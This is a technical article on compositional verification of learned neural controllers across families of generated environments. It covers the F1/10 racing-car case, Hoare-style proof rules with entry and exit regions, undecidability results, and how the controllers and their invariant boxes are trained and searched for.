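# Compositional verification of learned controllers across families of generated environments

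## Learned controllers and environments built from components

Compositional verification shows that a system behaves correctly by checking each part separately and then checking that the parts fit together. Computer scientists developed the method for conventional software and hardware, and researchers have more recently extended it to learned controllers. A controller turns a machine's sensor readings into commands, such as a steering angle. A learned controller, usually a neural network, acquires this function through training instead of from equations written by an engineer. Neural networks are hard to analyse because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. The machines they steer also have to work in places whose layout nobody knew at training time, such as an unfamiliar building or road.

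Compositional verification can divide either the machine or its environment into parts. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) divides an automatic emergency braking system into perception, control and actuation, and attaches a separate contract to each. The work described here mostly divides the environment. A racetrack consists of straights and bends, and a floor plan consists of hallways and corners. If the controller can handle each kind of component, and always leaves one component in a condition from which it can handle the next, then it should handle any environment assembled from them.

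### A car that must drive any track

The standard example is a small autonomous racing car, the F1/10. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulation model of this car and five kinds of track segment, each 1.5 metres wide: a straight, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns. The car must drive any track built from these segments without hitting a wall.

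The car's *state* consists of the four numbers that determine its future motion in the model: its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v. An *action* is a throttle setting and a steering angle φ. Ivanov and colleagues fixed the throttle, so the controller only steers, choosing a new angle ten times a second. Between two choices the car moves according to a simplified model of a vehicle with front steering:

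- dx/dt = v cos θ and dy/dt = v sin θ
- dθ/dt = (v/ℓ) tan φ, where ℓ = 0.45 metres is the length of the car
- dv/dt = −c₁v + c₁c₂(a − c₃), where a = 16 is the throttle and the constants are c₁ = 1.633, c₂ = 0.2 and c₃ = 4

The last equation drives the speed towards c₂(a − c₃) = 2.4 metres per second.

The controller receives an *observation* rather than the state itself. Here the observation is 21 distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR), whose rays fan out from 115 degrees on one side of the car's heading to 115 degrees on the other. Each ray returns the distance to the nearest wall, up to 5 metres. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, a car approaching a sharp turn whose corner lies beyond the scanner's range receives the same readings as a car on a straight. Because the controller is a function from observations to actions, it outputs the same action in both places.

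State, observation and action form a *closed loop*. At each step, the state determines the observation, the controller turns the observation into an action, and the action changes the state. Verification has to cover the whole loop, because a car could still hit a wall even if an analyst had proved that its network's steering command never jumps when a laser reading changes slightly.

The closed loop needs two properties. *Safety* means that in every run from a permitted starting state, the car never touches a wall, even between the ten samples taken each second. A parked car is safe in this sense, so the loop also needs *progress*, which means that the car eventually completes every component it enters. Ivanov and colleagues call this liveness and define it over endless runs, in which the car must pass from one segment to the next infinitely often.

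### Families of environments

Let Σ be a finite alphabet with one letter for each kind of component. An environment is a sequence of letters, and an *environment family* is the set of all sequences that the rules of assembly allow. For the racing car, Σ has five letters and any segment may follow any other, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 tracks of exactly ten segments and 12,207,030 tracks of one to ten segments. With no limit on length, the family is infinite. A letter can also stand for more than one shape. The straight may have any length above a minimum, so even a track of one straight represents infinitely many physical roads.

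Engineers can generate concrete members of such a family with Scenic, a programming language for describing the surroundings of cars and robots. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a scenario as a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the moving agents in them. Each run of a Scenic program draws one scene, and a simulator plays it out. A program of about 20 lines can describe bumper-to-bumper traffic and produce a different traffic jam each time.

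Scenic treats scenarios as building blocks. In *sequential composition* one scenario starts when another ends. The statement `do choose` picks one scenario at random from a list, with weights if the programmer wants them, and `do shuffle` runs every scenario on the list in a random order. (Scenic can also run scenarios in parallel, for example to place two parked cars on the same street.) Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, apply the three operators to a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. A fixed sequence of these four describes one road layout. A choice among them describes four, and a shuffle describes 4! = 24. The operators also work inside loops. If each segment of the racetrack were a Scenic scenario, two lines would generate the whole family:

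```
while True:
    do choose Straight, Left90, Right90, Left120, Right120
```

Unlike the set of sequences alone, such a program gives each sequence a probability. With equal weights, each track of ten segments has a probability of one in 9,765,625. An estimate from simulation depends on these probabilities, but a proof about all tracks does not.

### Why testing and whole-track analysis fall short

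The obvious way to check a controller is to run it in many generated environments. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) did this for a self-driving car turning right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed. The tests varied only when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The car came too close to the pedestrian in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests. The dangerous values followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests could have revealed. The team then repeated seven of the tests on a real test track, and the car hit the pedestrian dummy in one of 23 runs.

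Testing is good at finding failures but gives much weaker evidence that none remain, because each test covers only one point of the family. Driving the racing car once on each of 1,294 different ten-segment tracks would sample about 0.013% of the tracks of that length, each from a single starting state. A cleverer search only helps find failures. Falsification, the deliberate search for violations, yields counterexamples but, as Vin and colleagues point out, no probability that the system will work in a given environment.

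A second approach fixes one track and covers all starting states at once. It uses the *reachable set*, which contains every state the closed loop can reach from a given set of starting states. If the car touches no wall in any reachable state, it is safe on that track. No general algorithm can compute this set exactly for systems of this kind, so verification tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the car touches no wall in any state of the over-approximation, it is proved safe. If it touches a wall in some of those states, the result is inconclusive, because the car might never reach them.

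The excess accumulates because the tool encloses the true set in a slightly larger shape, moves the whole shape forward one step, then encloses the result again, repeating this at every step. Suppose, for illustration, that the computed set grows by 5% at each control step. A range that starts 0.5 centimetres wide grows to about 15 centimetres after 70 steps, or seven seconds of driving. After 14 seconds it is 4.6 metres wide, three times the width of the track, and the computation can no longer prove anything.

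Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tracked the same car for seven seconds through a single 90-degree turn, from starting positions spanning 20 centimetres. To keep the error small, they had to analyse this range in separate slices of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres. For one network with 41 laser rays as input, a slice took 3.3 hours on average, and 2 of the 100 slices had not finished after 24 hours. For several other networks, they gave up on 0.1-centimetre slices after ten hours. A successful analysis of a longer track would hold only for that track, and replacing its fourth segment would mean repeating the computation from there onwards.

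### Hoare triples and hybrid automata

The compositional approach still uses reachable sets but computes them for one component at a time. The logic that connects the components comes from program verification. In 1969 Tony Hoare proposed reasoning about programs with statements of the form {P} C {Q}, now known as *Hoare triples*, where P is the precondition, C is a piece of program and Q is the postcondition. The triple means that if C starts in a state where P is true and finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} is a valid triple. If {P} C {Q} and {Q} D {R} are both valid, then so is {P} C; D {R}, and this follows without analyzing C or D again.

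For the racing car, C is the closed loop running on one segment. P is the *entry region*, the set of states in which the car may start the segment, and Q is the *exit region*, the set of states in which it must leave. The car's triple must be stronger than Hoare's in two ways. It must rule out collisions between entry and exit, whereas Hoare's triple doesn't restrict intermediate states, since a program can pass through odd ones without harm. It must also guarantee that the car reaches the exit, while Hoare's original triple doesn't require the program to terminate.

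Scenic also uses the word "precondition", but when a scenario's precondition fails, Scenic rejects that simulation and draws another. A verifier cannot discard failing cases and must show that the car satisfies the precondition every time it arrives.

Programs run in discrete steps but cars move continuously, so the argument also needs a model that handles both kinds of change. Ivanov and colleagues use a *hybrid automaton*. Its state consists of the component the car is in and the car's position, heading and speed within that component. Inside a component, the state evolves continuously according to the equations of motion and the controller's commands. Where one component joins the next, the automaton switches instantly. Each component has its own coordinate system, so the switch converts the car's position and heading to the new component's coordinates without moving the car.

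The automaton can switch from the end of any segment to the start of any of the five, and a proof of safety has to hold for every such switch. One automaton with five components therefore represents every track in the family, including the infinitely many longer than ten segments. Ivanov and colleagues proved that checks on single components and single joins are enough to guarantee safety and progress on all these tracks, and they carried out those checks for the simulated car.

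### Proofs, bounds and estimates

Their proof covers every run, from any starting state in the entry region and through any sequence of segments, and it involves no probabilities. It requires a model with exact equations for the walls, the laser rays and the motion of the car.

Cameras and large perception networks rarely allow such a model. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the network's mistakes as random and bounds the probability of failure. Suppose that whenever the car's state on entering a component follows a distribution from an agreed set, the chance of failure on that component is at most ε, and a car that survives leaves with a distribution in the same set. Then the chance of failure over any sequence of k components is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, or about 9.6% for ε = 0.01 and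 ten components. The bound relies on error rates measured on a dataset, so it can mislead if the dataset does not resemble the conditions on the road.

A statistical estimate requires only a simulator. The analyst runs the system many times, counts successes, and attaches a margin of error. Pomalapally and colleagues simulated a straight followed by an intersection 1,000 times and found that the car obeyed a rule against lingering at low speed in 67.5% of runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples, the true probability lies within about 4.3 percentage points of that figure with 95% confidence. Their compositional method, which analyzed the straight and the intersection only separately, estimated the probability at 70.7%. Both numbers refer to the mix of starting states and road layouts that the simulator drew. If that mix changes, the probability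 may change too, and an average over many tracks can be high even if the car fails every time on one rare track.

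## The proof rule that covers every sequence of components

Chaining Hoare triples segment by segment is enough for one known track, but a family has no longest track, so the chaining would never finish. Loops in programs pose the same problem, because we may not know in advance how many times a loop will run.

*Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces the solution to 1949, when Alan Turing proposed that a programmer should supply "a number of definite assertions which can be checked individually". In 1967 Robert Floyd asked for every loop to contain an assertion that holds each time execution reaches it. Two years later Hoare turned the idea into the rule that if {P and B} S {P} is valid, then so is {P} while B do S {P and not B}. The assertion P is a *loop invariant*, and checking the loop body S once covers any number of repetitions.

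Hoare's example divides x by y by repeated subtraction. The program starts with r = x and q = 0, and as long as y ≤ r it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + yq. It holds at the start, and each pass preserves it because (r − y) + y(q + 1) = r + yq. When the loop ends, r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder.

Driving a generated track is also a loop. Its body is "drive one segment of any kind", and the entry regions act as the invariant. Ivanov and colleagues' rule adapts this idea to a system that moves continuously and may meet a different component on each pass.

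### The four conditions

Let z stand for a state of the hybrid automaton and q for the component the car is in. Some states are *switching states*, in which the automaton passes to a new component. For the car these are the states at the end of a segment, and the switch happens as soon as the car reaches one of them. Every component q has an entry region Pre(q) and an exit region Post(q). The rule then has four conditions:

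- **Compatibility condition 1:** every initial state lies in an entry region.
- **Compatibility condition 2:** every state in an exit region is a switching state.
- **Verification condition 1:** for every state z in Pre(q) there is a time t > 0 such that the closed loop, started in z, is in Post(q) at time t, is safe at every moment from 0 to t, and is in no switching state before t.
- **Verification condition 2:** for every state z in an exit region and every switch from z to z′ that the automaton allows, z′ lies in an entry region.

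If all four conditions hold, the controller is safe and makes progress on every sequence of components. Ivanov and colleagues enforce the compatibility conditions when they construct the regions, so only the verification conditions need checking. Verification condition 1 requires one *component check* for each component, and verification condition 2 requires one *join check* for each pair of components.

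The clause about switching states in verification condition 1 requires the first switching state that the car reaches to lie in the exit region. Without this clause, a car could cross the end of a segment too close to the wall, outside the exit region. The automaton would switch at that moment, and verification condition 2 would not constrain where the car lands, because it covers only switches out of exit regions. Compatibility condition 2 keeps states in the middle of a segment out of the exit region. Otherwise, a car could satisfy the component check at such a state, drive on without switching, and hit a wall later.

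### Induction over joins

The proof is by induction on the joins between components. By compatibility condition 1, the car starts in an entry region. Suppose it has just entered a component in a state inside that component's entry region. By verification condition 1, it drives safely to the exit region and does not switch before reaching it. By compatibility condition 2, it switches there, and by verification condition 2, it lands in the entry region of whatever component comes next. So the car enters every component in a state inside that component's entry region.

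Progress follows directly, since after every join there is another. For safety, the induction shows that the car is safe up to the n-th join, for every n, but this covers all time only if every moment comes before some join. If the joins happened after 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 of a second and so on, infinitely many would occur within the first second, and the induction would not cover anything afterwards. Ivanov and colleagues assume that there are no such runs, which are called *Zeno* runs. The assumption holds for the racing car because it has to cross a whole segment between two joins at no more than 2.4 metres per second, and even one metre of track takes more than 0.4 seconds at that speed.

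The argument does not depend on how the next component is chosen. The guarantee would hold even if an opponent watched the car and laid each new segment just before the car arrived, as long as the new segment did not change the laser readings inside the old one.

### Thirty checks for infinitely many tracks

For the racing car's five kinds of segment, five component checks and 5 × 5 = 25 join checks cover every track of any length. In general, n components need n component checks and at most n² join checks.

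A component check is much harder than a join check because it has to follow the neural network, the laser readings and the car's motion through a whole segment. A join check involves neither the network nor any motion, because a switch only changes coordinates. This change is an *affine* map, a rotation or other linear transformation followed by a shift. If the regions are convex polytopes (bounded shapes with flat faces and no dents), the map turns the exit region into another convex polytope. That polytope lies inside the next entry region exactly when all its corners do, so a computer can test each corner against the linear inequalities that define that region.

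The regions for the 90-degree right turn show how this works. In the turn's own coordinates, with lengths in metres and angles in radians, the exit region found by Ivanov and colleagues is the box

x ∈ [8, 8.24], y ∈ [5.67, 5.75], θ ∈ [−0.0042, 0.002], v = 2.4.

The map x′ = 6.5 − y, y′ = x − 8, θ′ = θ + π/2 converts these numbers into the distance x′ from the left wall, the distance y′ from the start of the next segment, and the heading θ′ relative to that segment. The result is

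x′ ∈ [0.75, 0.83], y′ ∈ [0, 0.24], θ′ ∈ [π/2 − 0.0042, π/2 + 0.002], v = 2.4,

which is exactly the entry region. Equality is enough for containment, so the check succeeds. All five components have this same entry region, so the 25 join checks reduce to five, one for each exit region. Watson and colleagues use the same pattern for failure probabilities, with one condition serving as precondition and postcondition of every component.

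Roboticists used a similar test before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) defines a funnel as a short manoeuvre with a guarantee about where the robot can end up, given where it starts. Two funnels combine into another funnel if the outlet of the first lies inside the inlet of the second. The racing car's rule applies this test to every allowed pair, so it doesn't depend on a particular plan.

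Straights need an extra argument because they may have any length above a minimum. Ivanov and colleagues use a second induction within the straight. They choose a small *recurrent set* of lateral positions, headings and speeds and prove two facts about it. First, a car that enters the straight reaches the recurrent set before it could have driven the minimum length. Second, a car in the recurrent set later returns to it at least some fixed distance further along, and its lateral position, heading and speed stay within the limits of the exit region in the meantime. Applying the second fact repeatedly shows that the car reaches the end of a straight of any length. The car may leave the recurrent set between visits, which matters because a car pointing slightly to the right drifts right for a moment even if the controller is already correcting it.

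### A one-dimensional example

A simplified car shows when the rule succeeds and when it fails. Let the car's state at each join be a single number e, its offset from the centre line, with positive values on one side and negative values on the other. The walls stand at e = ±0.6. Each component turns the offset on entry into an offset on exit:

- straight: e → 0.5e
- left: e → 0.5e + 0.1
- right: e → 0.5e − 0.1

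We assume that within a component the offset moves steadily from its entry value to its exit value, so the car hits a wall only if an exit offset is beyond ±0.6.

In this example, all three components have the entry region [−0.2, 0.2]. A straight maps it to [−0.1, 0.1], a left to [0, 0.2] and a right to [−0.2, 0]. All three results lie inside [−0.2, 0.2], so the rule proves that the car is safe on every sequence.

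The proof fails for the smaller region [−0.15, 0.15], because a left maps its upper end to 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.175, which lies outside. The car is still safe from every state in this region, because they all belong to [−0.2, 0.2], so the failed proof shows only that the region is the wrong invariant. Shrinking a region leaves the controller fewer entry states to handle, but it must then bring the car out within a smaller range. Here a symmetric region [−a, a] works if 0.5a + 0.1 ≤ a, so a must be at least 0.2. It can be as large as 0.6, where the walls are.

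Computation errors use up some of this room. If a verification tool inflates every exit interval by 0.02 on each side, the requirement becomes 0.5a + 0.12 ≤ a. The region [−0.2, 0.2] no longer satisfies this, but [−0.24, 0.24] does. For this reason, Ivanov and colleagues slightly enlarged the car's regions before verifying the turns.

Suppose next that the controller is worse at left turns, so that left becomes e → 0.9e + 0.1. From e = 0 the offset after n lefts in a row is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

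| Left turns | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.100 | 0.190 | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.570 | 0.613 |

The car survives eight left turns and crashes on the ninth. Testing single components would not reveal the problem, since one left from anywhere in [−0.2, 0.2] ends at 0.28 at most. Testing pairs would not reveal it either, since two lefts end at 0.352 at most. Testing whole tracks at random would probably miss it too, because only four of the 59,049 ten-segment tracks that these three components can form make a car starting at 0 crash. A random sample of 1,000 tracks would include none of those four about 93% of the time.

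The join check fails because a left maps [−0.2, 0.2] to [−0.08, 0.28], which does not fit inside the region. No other region between the walls works either, because repeated lefts pull every offset between the walls towards 1, so no such region can contain all the offsets that follow from it. The proof fails here because the controller is actually unsafe on some tracks.

### Families that forbid some sequences

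An environment family often has rules about which component may follow which. Verification condition 2 covers only the switches that the automaton allows, so every forbidden pair removes a join check. If the racetrack rules forbade a 120-degree turn directly after another 120-degree turn, 21 of the 25 pairs would remain. The component checks can also become easier, because a component's entry region then has to include only the exits of the components that may come before it.

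Some rules restrict longer stretches of track without forbidding any pair. Suppose the simplified car keeps its bad left turn, but no track may contain more than two lefts in a row. A left may still follow a left, so the entry region for left turns would have to contain its own image under the left-turn map, which is impossible between the walls. One region per component is therefore not enough. The remedy is to give each state of the grammar its own region, where the grammar's state records how many lefts have just occurred:

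| Lefts just completed | Region | After a left | After a straight | After a right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−0.2, 0.2] | [−0.08, 0.28] | [−0.1, 0.1] | [−0.2, 0] |
| 1 | [−0.08, 0.28] | [0.028, 0.352] | [−0.04, 0.14] | [−0.14, 0.04] |
| 2 | [0.028, 0.352] | forbidden | [0.014, 0.176] | [−0.086, 0.076] |

Each left leads into the region of the next row, and each straight or right leads back into [−0.2, 0.2], so the car is safe on every permitted track. This proof requires more checks because the automaton needs a separate copy of a component for each grammar state where it can occur. Here that gives eight component checks instead of three.

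In *Invariance in Constrained Switching Systems* (2017), Athanasopoulos, Smpoukis and Jungers study such collections of regions for linear systems and call them invariant multi-sets. Their smallest example multiplies a number by either −2 or 0.25 at each step, and never by −2 twice in a row. No single interval is invariant except the point 0, because multiplying by −2 doubles an interval's width. Two intervals together form an invariant multi-set. The number stays in [−0.5, 0.5] whenever either factor may come next and in [−1, 1] just after a multiplication by −2. Athanasopoulos and colleagues point out that a stable system of this kind need not have a single invariant region but always has an invariant multi-set.

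### Adding or changing a component

A compositional proof consists of separate pieces, so a change to the system need not invalidate all of them. Which pieces survive depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Component checks | Join checks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a component | all survive | all survive |
| Add a sixth component, with the same controller and regions | one new check | 11 new checks |
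| Retrain part of the controller | repeat all | all survive |
| Enlarge an entry region | repeat for the added states | all survive if the exit region stays the same |
| Shrink an entry region | all survive | repeat for joins into that region |

The third row is the most demanding. The racing car's controller contains separate networks for different kinds of turn and a *mode predictor*, a learned classifier that uses the laser readings to guess which component the car is in and selects the network that steers. The predictor can be wrong and may, for instance, select the network for straights as the car approaches a sharp turn. Ivanov and colleagues therefore stress that verification condition 1, although it concerns a single component, is a property of the whole controller, including the predictor and the networks trained for other components.

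A sixth kind of segment would normally need a new steering network and a predictor that can recognise the segment. The new predictor would invalidate all five existing component checks, even though the old segments and their steering networks were unchanged. An analyst could keep an old check only by proving that the new predictor makes the same choices as the old one in every situation that can arise on that segment. The join checks would still hold, because they involve only the regions and the shape of the track.

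A new component can also require changes to the regions. If the original simplified car gets a hairpin with e → 0.5e + 0.2, the hairpin maps the entry region [−0.2, 0.2] to [0.1, 0.3], which extends beyond that region. Enlarging the entry region to [−0.2, 0.4] works because straight, left, right and hairpin map it to [−0.1, 0.2], [0, 0.3], [−0.2, 0.1] and [0.1, 0.4], all of which lie within it. The old results for offsets up to 0.2 remain valid, but each old component needs a further check for offsets between 0.2 and 0.4.

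Reuse is easier when a known plan, rather than a learned predictor, selects the controller. *VeRecycle* (2025) considers a robot that crosses a building using a separate control policy for each passage between two rooms. Each policy has a certificate that guarantees a minimum probability of success. When the robot's dynamics change in part of the building, the method first determines, separately for each policy, what the old certificate still guarantees.

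### Safe systems without a simple proof

A proof rule is *complete* if it can prove every true statement of the intended kind. The rule for components is complete in one sense. Suppose the controller is safe and makes progress on every sequence, and spends some time in each component it enters. Let the entry region Pre(q) be the set of all states in which some run starts or enters component q, and let the exit region Post(q) be the set of all states in which some run leaves it. Then all four conditions of the rule hold. Initial states lie in entry regions, and exit regions contain only switching states. The car drives safely from any state in Pre(q) to its next switch, which lies in Post(q) by definition. Every switch out of Post(q) continues some run, so it lands in an entry region.

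The regions in this argument may be impossible to write down in a useful form. If the original simplified car starts at 0, the offsets it can have at a join are exactly the whole-number multiples of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on that lie strictly between −0.2 and 0.2. There are infinitely many of these offsets, with missing values between any two. The proof worked because the interval [−0.2, 0.2] includes the missing values and is still closed under all three maps.

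Hoare logic has the same problem. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) explains that Hoare's rules are incomplete when assertions must be first-order formulas, because such formulas cannot express every loop invariant. The paper avoids this by allowing any set of states as an assertion. A verification tool cannot allow arbitrary sets, because it has to store each one and compute with it.

Some systems are safe, but no invariant made of finitely many boxes or polytopes can prove it. *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation* (Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in the plane. A point starts at (1, 0) and repeatedly rotates about the origin by the same angle, about 63.4 degrees. It stays on the circle of radius 1 around the origin, so it never reaches (2, 0), and the circle is an invariant that proves this. The angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn,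 so the point never returns to the same place but comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. Fijalkow and colleagues show that no finite combination of polygons is closed under this rotation, except the whole plane. A controller that let a car weave from side to side without settling could behave the same way, and a search confined to boxes or polytopes would then fail even though the car was safe.

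### What no algorithm can decide

No tool can, for every neural controller, find a proof if the controller is safe and a crash if it is not. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. They considered networks built from the function max(0, x), in environments whose rules are piecewise linear (linear on each of finitely many pieces). They showed that whether all runs eventually reach a given condition is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every such system.

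Their proof uses the closed loop to simulate a Turing machine. The loop's state records the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head, and the tape contents to the left and right of the head, encoded as two real numbers. Each step of the loop performs one step of the machine, and the condition to be reached is that the machine has halted. An algorithm that answered the question for every closed loop would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The environment can do all the computing while the agent does nothing, or the network can do it in a trivial environment. Safety over unlimited time is also undecidable, because the constructed system is deterministic and has one starting state, so asking whether it *never* reaches the condition is the same question with the answers reversed.

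The theorem rules out a method that always stops with the right answer. It still allows a proof for a particular controller, and it allows a rule that sometimes reaches no verdict, such as the rule for components. The construction relies on real numbers with unlimited digits, and in a physical car the slightest disturbance would erase the tape. The question becomes decidable if the number of steps has a fixed limit, and Akintunde and colleagues built a tool that answers it in that case. But a fixed limit excludes tracks of unlimited length.

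When any component can come next, verification can be undecidable even without a neural network. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *The boundedness of all products of a pair of matrices is undecidable*, show that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of matrices, whether all products of the two, in any order and of any length, stay within some bound. Each matrix can represent one kind of track segment that transforms the car's deviation from its ideal path. No general method can then tell whether the deviation stays bounded on all tracks, even with only two kinds of segment and linear behaviour.

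Deciding whether suitable regions exist is also undecidable in general. Fijalkow and colleagues consider nine linear maps on a three-dimensional state, again applied in any order. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether there is a region, made of finitely many polyhedra and including its boundary, that contains the starting point, excludes a given bad point and is closed under all nine maps. This left open the case of a single convex polyhedron at each point of a program, which corresponds to one convex region per component. Monniaux (2026) proves in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* that this case is undecidable too, even for deterministic programs with six numerical variables and only linear arithmetic.

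Monniaux also notes that a computer can list all candidate polyhedra and test each one, so it will eventually find a suitable invariant if one exists, but it may search for ever if none does. For linear programs, the existence of a suitable invariant becomes decidable if the shape is fixed in advance, for example as a box. Ivanov and colleagues restrict their regions to boxes, but this result does not apply to their racing car, because its equations contain sines and cosines and its networks are not linear. When their search for boxes fails, they have no general way of knowing whether better regions exist. One practical response is to train a different controller.

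## Training the controllers and finding the entry and exit regions

The proof rule needs a controller that leaves every component in a state from which it can drive the next one. A network that has only learned to reach the end of a segment may arrive there close to a wall and pointing towards it. Ivanov and colleagues therefore start with a rough choice of entry and exit regions and train networks to drive from one to the other. Then they compute new regions that fit what the trained networks do, and try to verify the result. If they find no suitable regions or the verification fails, they change the rewards or the initial regions and start again.

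### Training one component at a time

The networks learn by reinforcement learning. A network drives a simulated car, a *reward function* scores every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total score. Each training run covers one component and begins in a state drawn uniformly from the entry region, so the network practises on the same range of states that the component check will later cover. For a right turn, Ivanov and colleagues score each step as follows:

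- **Before the turn:** 5 points, minus a penalty proportional to the car's distance from the middle of the lane.
- **During the turn:** 5 points, minus 3 times the difference between the car's heading and the angle of the turn.
- **After the turn:** 5 points, plus 10 times the distance covered in the new direction, minus the penalty for distance from the middle.
- **Crash:** a loss of 100 points.

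The penalty for distance from the middle mainly helps the proof. Cars that all finish a turn near the middle finish in nearly the same state, so the exit region is small and can fit inside the next entry region. The penalty does little for a single turn, because a car that finishes 30 centimetres off-centre has still driven it safely. Ivanov and colleagues found it hard to keep the car in the middle after 120-degree turns, and for those turns they used a penalty weight of 0.5 instead of 3.

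The general scheme trains one network per component, but the racing car needed only two, one trained on right turns of 90 degrees and the other on right turns of 120 degrees. For a left turn, the controller mirrors the laser readings and reverses the steering command. On a straight, it uses the 90-degree network, which already steers towards the middle. Each network has two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons and took about 15 minutes to train. The small size also makes later verification easier, because the verification tool has to follow the computation through every neuron.

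### Guessing the component from the laser readings

The controller also has a mode predictor, made up of six more small networks, that selects which network steers. The first identifies the component that the car has just entered. The other five are *exit detectors*, one for each kind of component, and each outputs 1 if the car has left its component and 0 otherwise. At every step, the controller runs the exit detector for the currently predicted component and keeps that prediction until the detector outputs 1. The first network then makes a new prediction from the current laser readings.

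To train these networks, Ivanov and colleagues recorded laser scans during simulated drives and divided each segment into its first 50 centimetres and the rest. They trained the exit detector for left turns, for example, to output 0 on scans from anywhere in a left turn and 1 on scans from the first 50 centimetres of the other four components. They trained the naming network on equal numbers of scans from the beginnings of segments and from the rest, so that it could also name a component the car had entered a while before.

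This design lets the predictor recover from a wrong prediction. Suppose the car enters a sharp left turn and the naming network outputs "right turn". The next scan does not look like a right turn, so the exit detector for right turns should output 1 a tenth of a second later, and the naming network then makes a new prediction. The predictor cannot recover while two components look alike, as a straight and a sharp turn do until the corner comes within range. In simulated laps, the predictor was sometimes wrong far from a turn but switched to the correct component in time. Confusing a straight with a 90-degree right turn does not change the steering, because the same network steers in both.

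The stored guess is a form of memory. Two cars with identical laser readings may steer differently if their stored guesses differ, so a component check has to track the guess as well as the position, heading and speed.

### Finding regions from simulated runs

Once the networks are trained, an algorithm looks for regions that suit them. It represents each region as a box, with one interval for each state variable. An entry box must contain all the initial states of its component, and an exit box may contain only switching states, which takes care of the two compatibility conditions. The search then works in rounds:

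1. **Simulate.** Choose an entry or exit region at random and a random state in it. From an entry state, drive the car to the end of the component. From an exit state, choose a random next component and convert the state to its coordinates.
2. **Record examples.** If the car hits a wall, its starting state is an *unsafe example*, and the entry region must exclude it. If the car arrives outside the region where it should have arrived, the two states form an *implication example*: if the starting state is in its region, the arrival state must be in the next one.
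3. **Grow the boxes.** Begin with the smallest permitted boxes. Wherever an implication starts inside one box and arrives outside the next, stretch the next box just far enough to include the arrival state. Continue until every implication holds. If a box comes to contain an unsafe example or a state it may not contain, report failure.
4. **Repeat** from step 1 with the new boxes, for a fixed number of rounds.

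The algorithm needs implications because most states are neither good nor bad in themselves. Arriving 20 centimetres off-centre is acceptable if the next entry region extends that far, and the region can extend that far if the car can continue safely from there.

Ivanov and colleagues prove that step 3 always terminates. For a fixed set of examples with |I| implications, it needs at most |I| rounds of growth, because the boxes never shrink and each implication can therefore force an enlargement only once. Step 3 finds the smallest consistent boxes if any exist, and otherwise reports that there are none. The algorithm's boxes start inside any set of boxes consistent with the examples, and they stay inside it as they grow. This is because an implication that starts in one of the algorithm's boxes also starts in the corresponding consistent box, so the consistent boxes must contain the arrival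 state too.

The theorem applies only to the recorded examples. Another simulation might reach a state that violates the regions, and only the component checks cover all states. The search can also fail because the regions must be boxes, even when a region of another shape would work. If one run ends far to the right and another ends pointing to the right, the box must include the state where the car is far to the right and pointing right, even if no run produces it. The search can then fail if the car would crash from that state.

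### The search in one dimension

The simplified car from the previous section shows how the boxes grow. It turns an offset e into 0.5e on a straight, 0.5e + 0.1 on a left and 0.5e − 0.1 on a right. Suppose its initial offsets fill [−0.15, 0.15] and the simulations always include both ends of the current region. A left turn takes 0.15 to 0.175, so the region must extend to 0.175. Another left extends it to 0.1875, and the next to 0.19375. Right turns extend the lower end in the same way.

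| Round | Upper edge | Distance from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.19375 | 0.00625 |

The distance between the edge and 0.2 halves in every round, so the edge gets closer to 0.2 but never reaches it. After ten rounds the edge is within 0.00005 of 0.2, but a left turn from it still ends just outside the region. The component check would fail after any finite number of rounds. Purely random simulations would move the edge even more slowly, because they rarely start exactly at it.

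Enlarging the region slightly, to [−0.21, 0.21], solves the problem, because a left turn takes its upper end to 0.205. The car halves its offset on every component, so a region a little larger than necessary maps into its own interior. Enlarging the region also leaves room for over-approximation error, which is why Ivanov and colleagues did so for the racing car.

If the car instead has the bad left turn, e → 0.9e + 0.1, seven enlargements raise the region's upper edge to 0.593. A left turn from there takes the car to 0.634, beyond the wall at 0.6. The region now contains an unsafe example, so the algorithm correctly reports failure.

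### The regions found for the racing car

For the laser-guided car, the search produced the shared entry region used in the join check for the right turn. The region is 8 centimetres wide, in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, and extends 24 centimetres along the track, the distance the car covers between two control steps. Within it, the car must travel at exactly 2.4 metres per second and point at most 0.24 degrees to the right or 0.11 degrees to the left of the corridor's direction.

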